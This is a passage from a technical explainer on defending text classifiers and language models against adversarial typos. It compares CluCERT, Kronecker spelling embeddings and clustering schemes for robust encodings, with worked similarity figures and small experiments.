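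CluCERT does better as a practical defence. The DeepWordBug attack succeeded on 31.2% of SST-2 reviews against CluCERT and 47.4% against the masking method. Both used the open model Vicuna for this test. CluCERT was also more accurate on clean text, at 91.0% compared with 84.2%.

### Close but not identical

A system can give variants similar vectors instead of the same token. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) replaces a language model's learned table of token vectors with a fixed code for spelling, followed by a learned transformation. The code has one coordinate for each combination of a byte and a position. An ordinary English letter is one byte, so a token of n letters has n non-zero coordinates, each equal to 1/√n.

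The cosine similarity of two codes, which is 1 for identical strings and 0 for strings with no letter in the same place, is then

(number of positions with the same letter) / √(nm),

where n and m are the lengths of the two strings. "Lome" has a similarity of 0.75 to both "love" and "lame", but "love" and "lame" have only 0.5 to each other. The code thus records that "lome" resembles both words without making the two words the same.

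The similarity depends a lot on the kind of typo. "Separate" and "seperate" agree in seven of eight positions, so their similarity is 0.88. An insertion shifts every later letter by one place, so "cxharming" agrees with "charming" only in the first letter and scores 0.12. The unrelated word "churning" scores 0.75 against "charming". An attacker who may insert a letter can therefore make a misspelling less similar to the original than an unrelated word is. Shravan lists as a limitation the reverse problem that different words can be very similar, as "compute" and "commute" are at 0.86.

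Shravan trained two language models of GPT-2's smallest size, one with Kronecker embeddings and one with an ordinary embedding table, and tested them on 110 pairs of prompts that differed by a single typo, such as "capital" and "capitla". The most likely next token was the same for both prompts in 55.5% of pairs with Kronecker embeddings and 47.3% with the ordinary table. Typos also changed the overall distribution of next-token probabilities slightly less with Kronecker embeddings.

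The difference of 8.2 points amounts to nine prompts, and the test used only one trained model of each kind, so much of the difference could be due to chance. The models also differed in that only the ordinary one used the same table for input and output. Both kept the usual tokenizer, which can split a misspelled word into pieces. The code then describes the spelling of each piece instead of the whole word. Even with the new embeddings, typos that were not chosen to change the prediction changed it in almost half of the pairs.

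If a word and its misspellings had similar vectors instead of one shared token, enumeration could not practically certify the classifier. Each misspelling would still be a different input, so a program would have to run the classifier on all 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable". The alternative is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, but standard transformers lack one. Even with such a bound, the vectors would have to be close, and one substitution in an eight-letter word moves its vector by 0.5, compared with about 1.41 between two words that have no letter in the same position.

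In exchange, the code preserves the spelling of unknown words, which a robust encoding replaces with a placeholder. When Shravan gave the models a prompt about the invented word "kronekticus", the one with Kronecker embeddings repeated the word correctly, while the other made up a definition and dropped the word. Keeping the spelling could matter for names and rare terms, which probably account for a large part of the accuracy that robust encodings lose on tasks such as RTE.

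### Better clusters from meaning, labels or context

The adjusted word vectors from Synonym Encoding could replace the indicator vectors in the fidelity score. They would suit it better than ordinary word vectors because they keep opposites apart, and the clusters would still work for many tasks. But separating words by meaning makes the encoding less stable. If "amusing" and "abusing" have different tokens, an attacker can change one token to the other with a single edit. Word meanings can help identify the most harmful merges, but those merges are still needed to prevent such attacks.

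**Labels.** For a single task, the theory of normalization suggests scoring a merge by how many more texts a classifier would get wrong because of it. Suppose "amusing" occurs in 70 positive and 10 negative reviews, and "abusing" in 3 positive and 17 negative ones. A classifier that uses only this word gets 87 of the 100 reviews right if the two have separate tokens and 73 if they share one, so the merge adds 14 errors. If "labor" occurs in 44 positive and 36 negative reviews and "labour" in 11 and 9, merging them adds no errors.

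This score also assigns no loss to merging "good" with "superb" if both occur mostly in positive reviews, although "superb" may be much stronger evidence in a mixed review. Rare words appear too few times in a training set for their counts to be reliable. The main drawback is that every new task would need its own clusters.

An encoding could use context and still be stable if it processed each sentence in two passes. The first pass would assign each word its token from the connected component encoding. The second would use the neighbouring words' tokens to select a smaller vocabulary of words that fit each position, with its own clusters. For example, the vocabulary might include "love" but not "lame" between "I" and "this", and the reverse after "are", so the typo "lome" would get a different token in each position.

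If the neighbours are vocabulary words, typos in them don't change their first tokens, so the shorter vocabulary stays the same. The program can still examine one word at a time, and the proof that each vocabulary word has a single reachable token applies within the shorter vocabulary. The context would be less precise, however, because the first reading turns "film" into "from". A word used in an unexpected way, such as "lame" as a verb, might be missing from the shorter vocabulary and get a wrong token or several reachable ones.

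Unknown words would cause more trouble than they do now, because a typo that changes the first token of a name may also change the vocabulary for the words on either side. The program would then have to list those words' tokens again for each possibility. The shorter vocabularies would be fixed only for examples with only one possible connected component encoding, about 62% in Jones and colleagues' experiments. In the other examples, one typo could change the tokens of several words.
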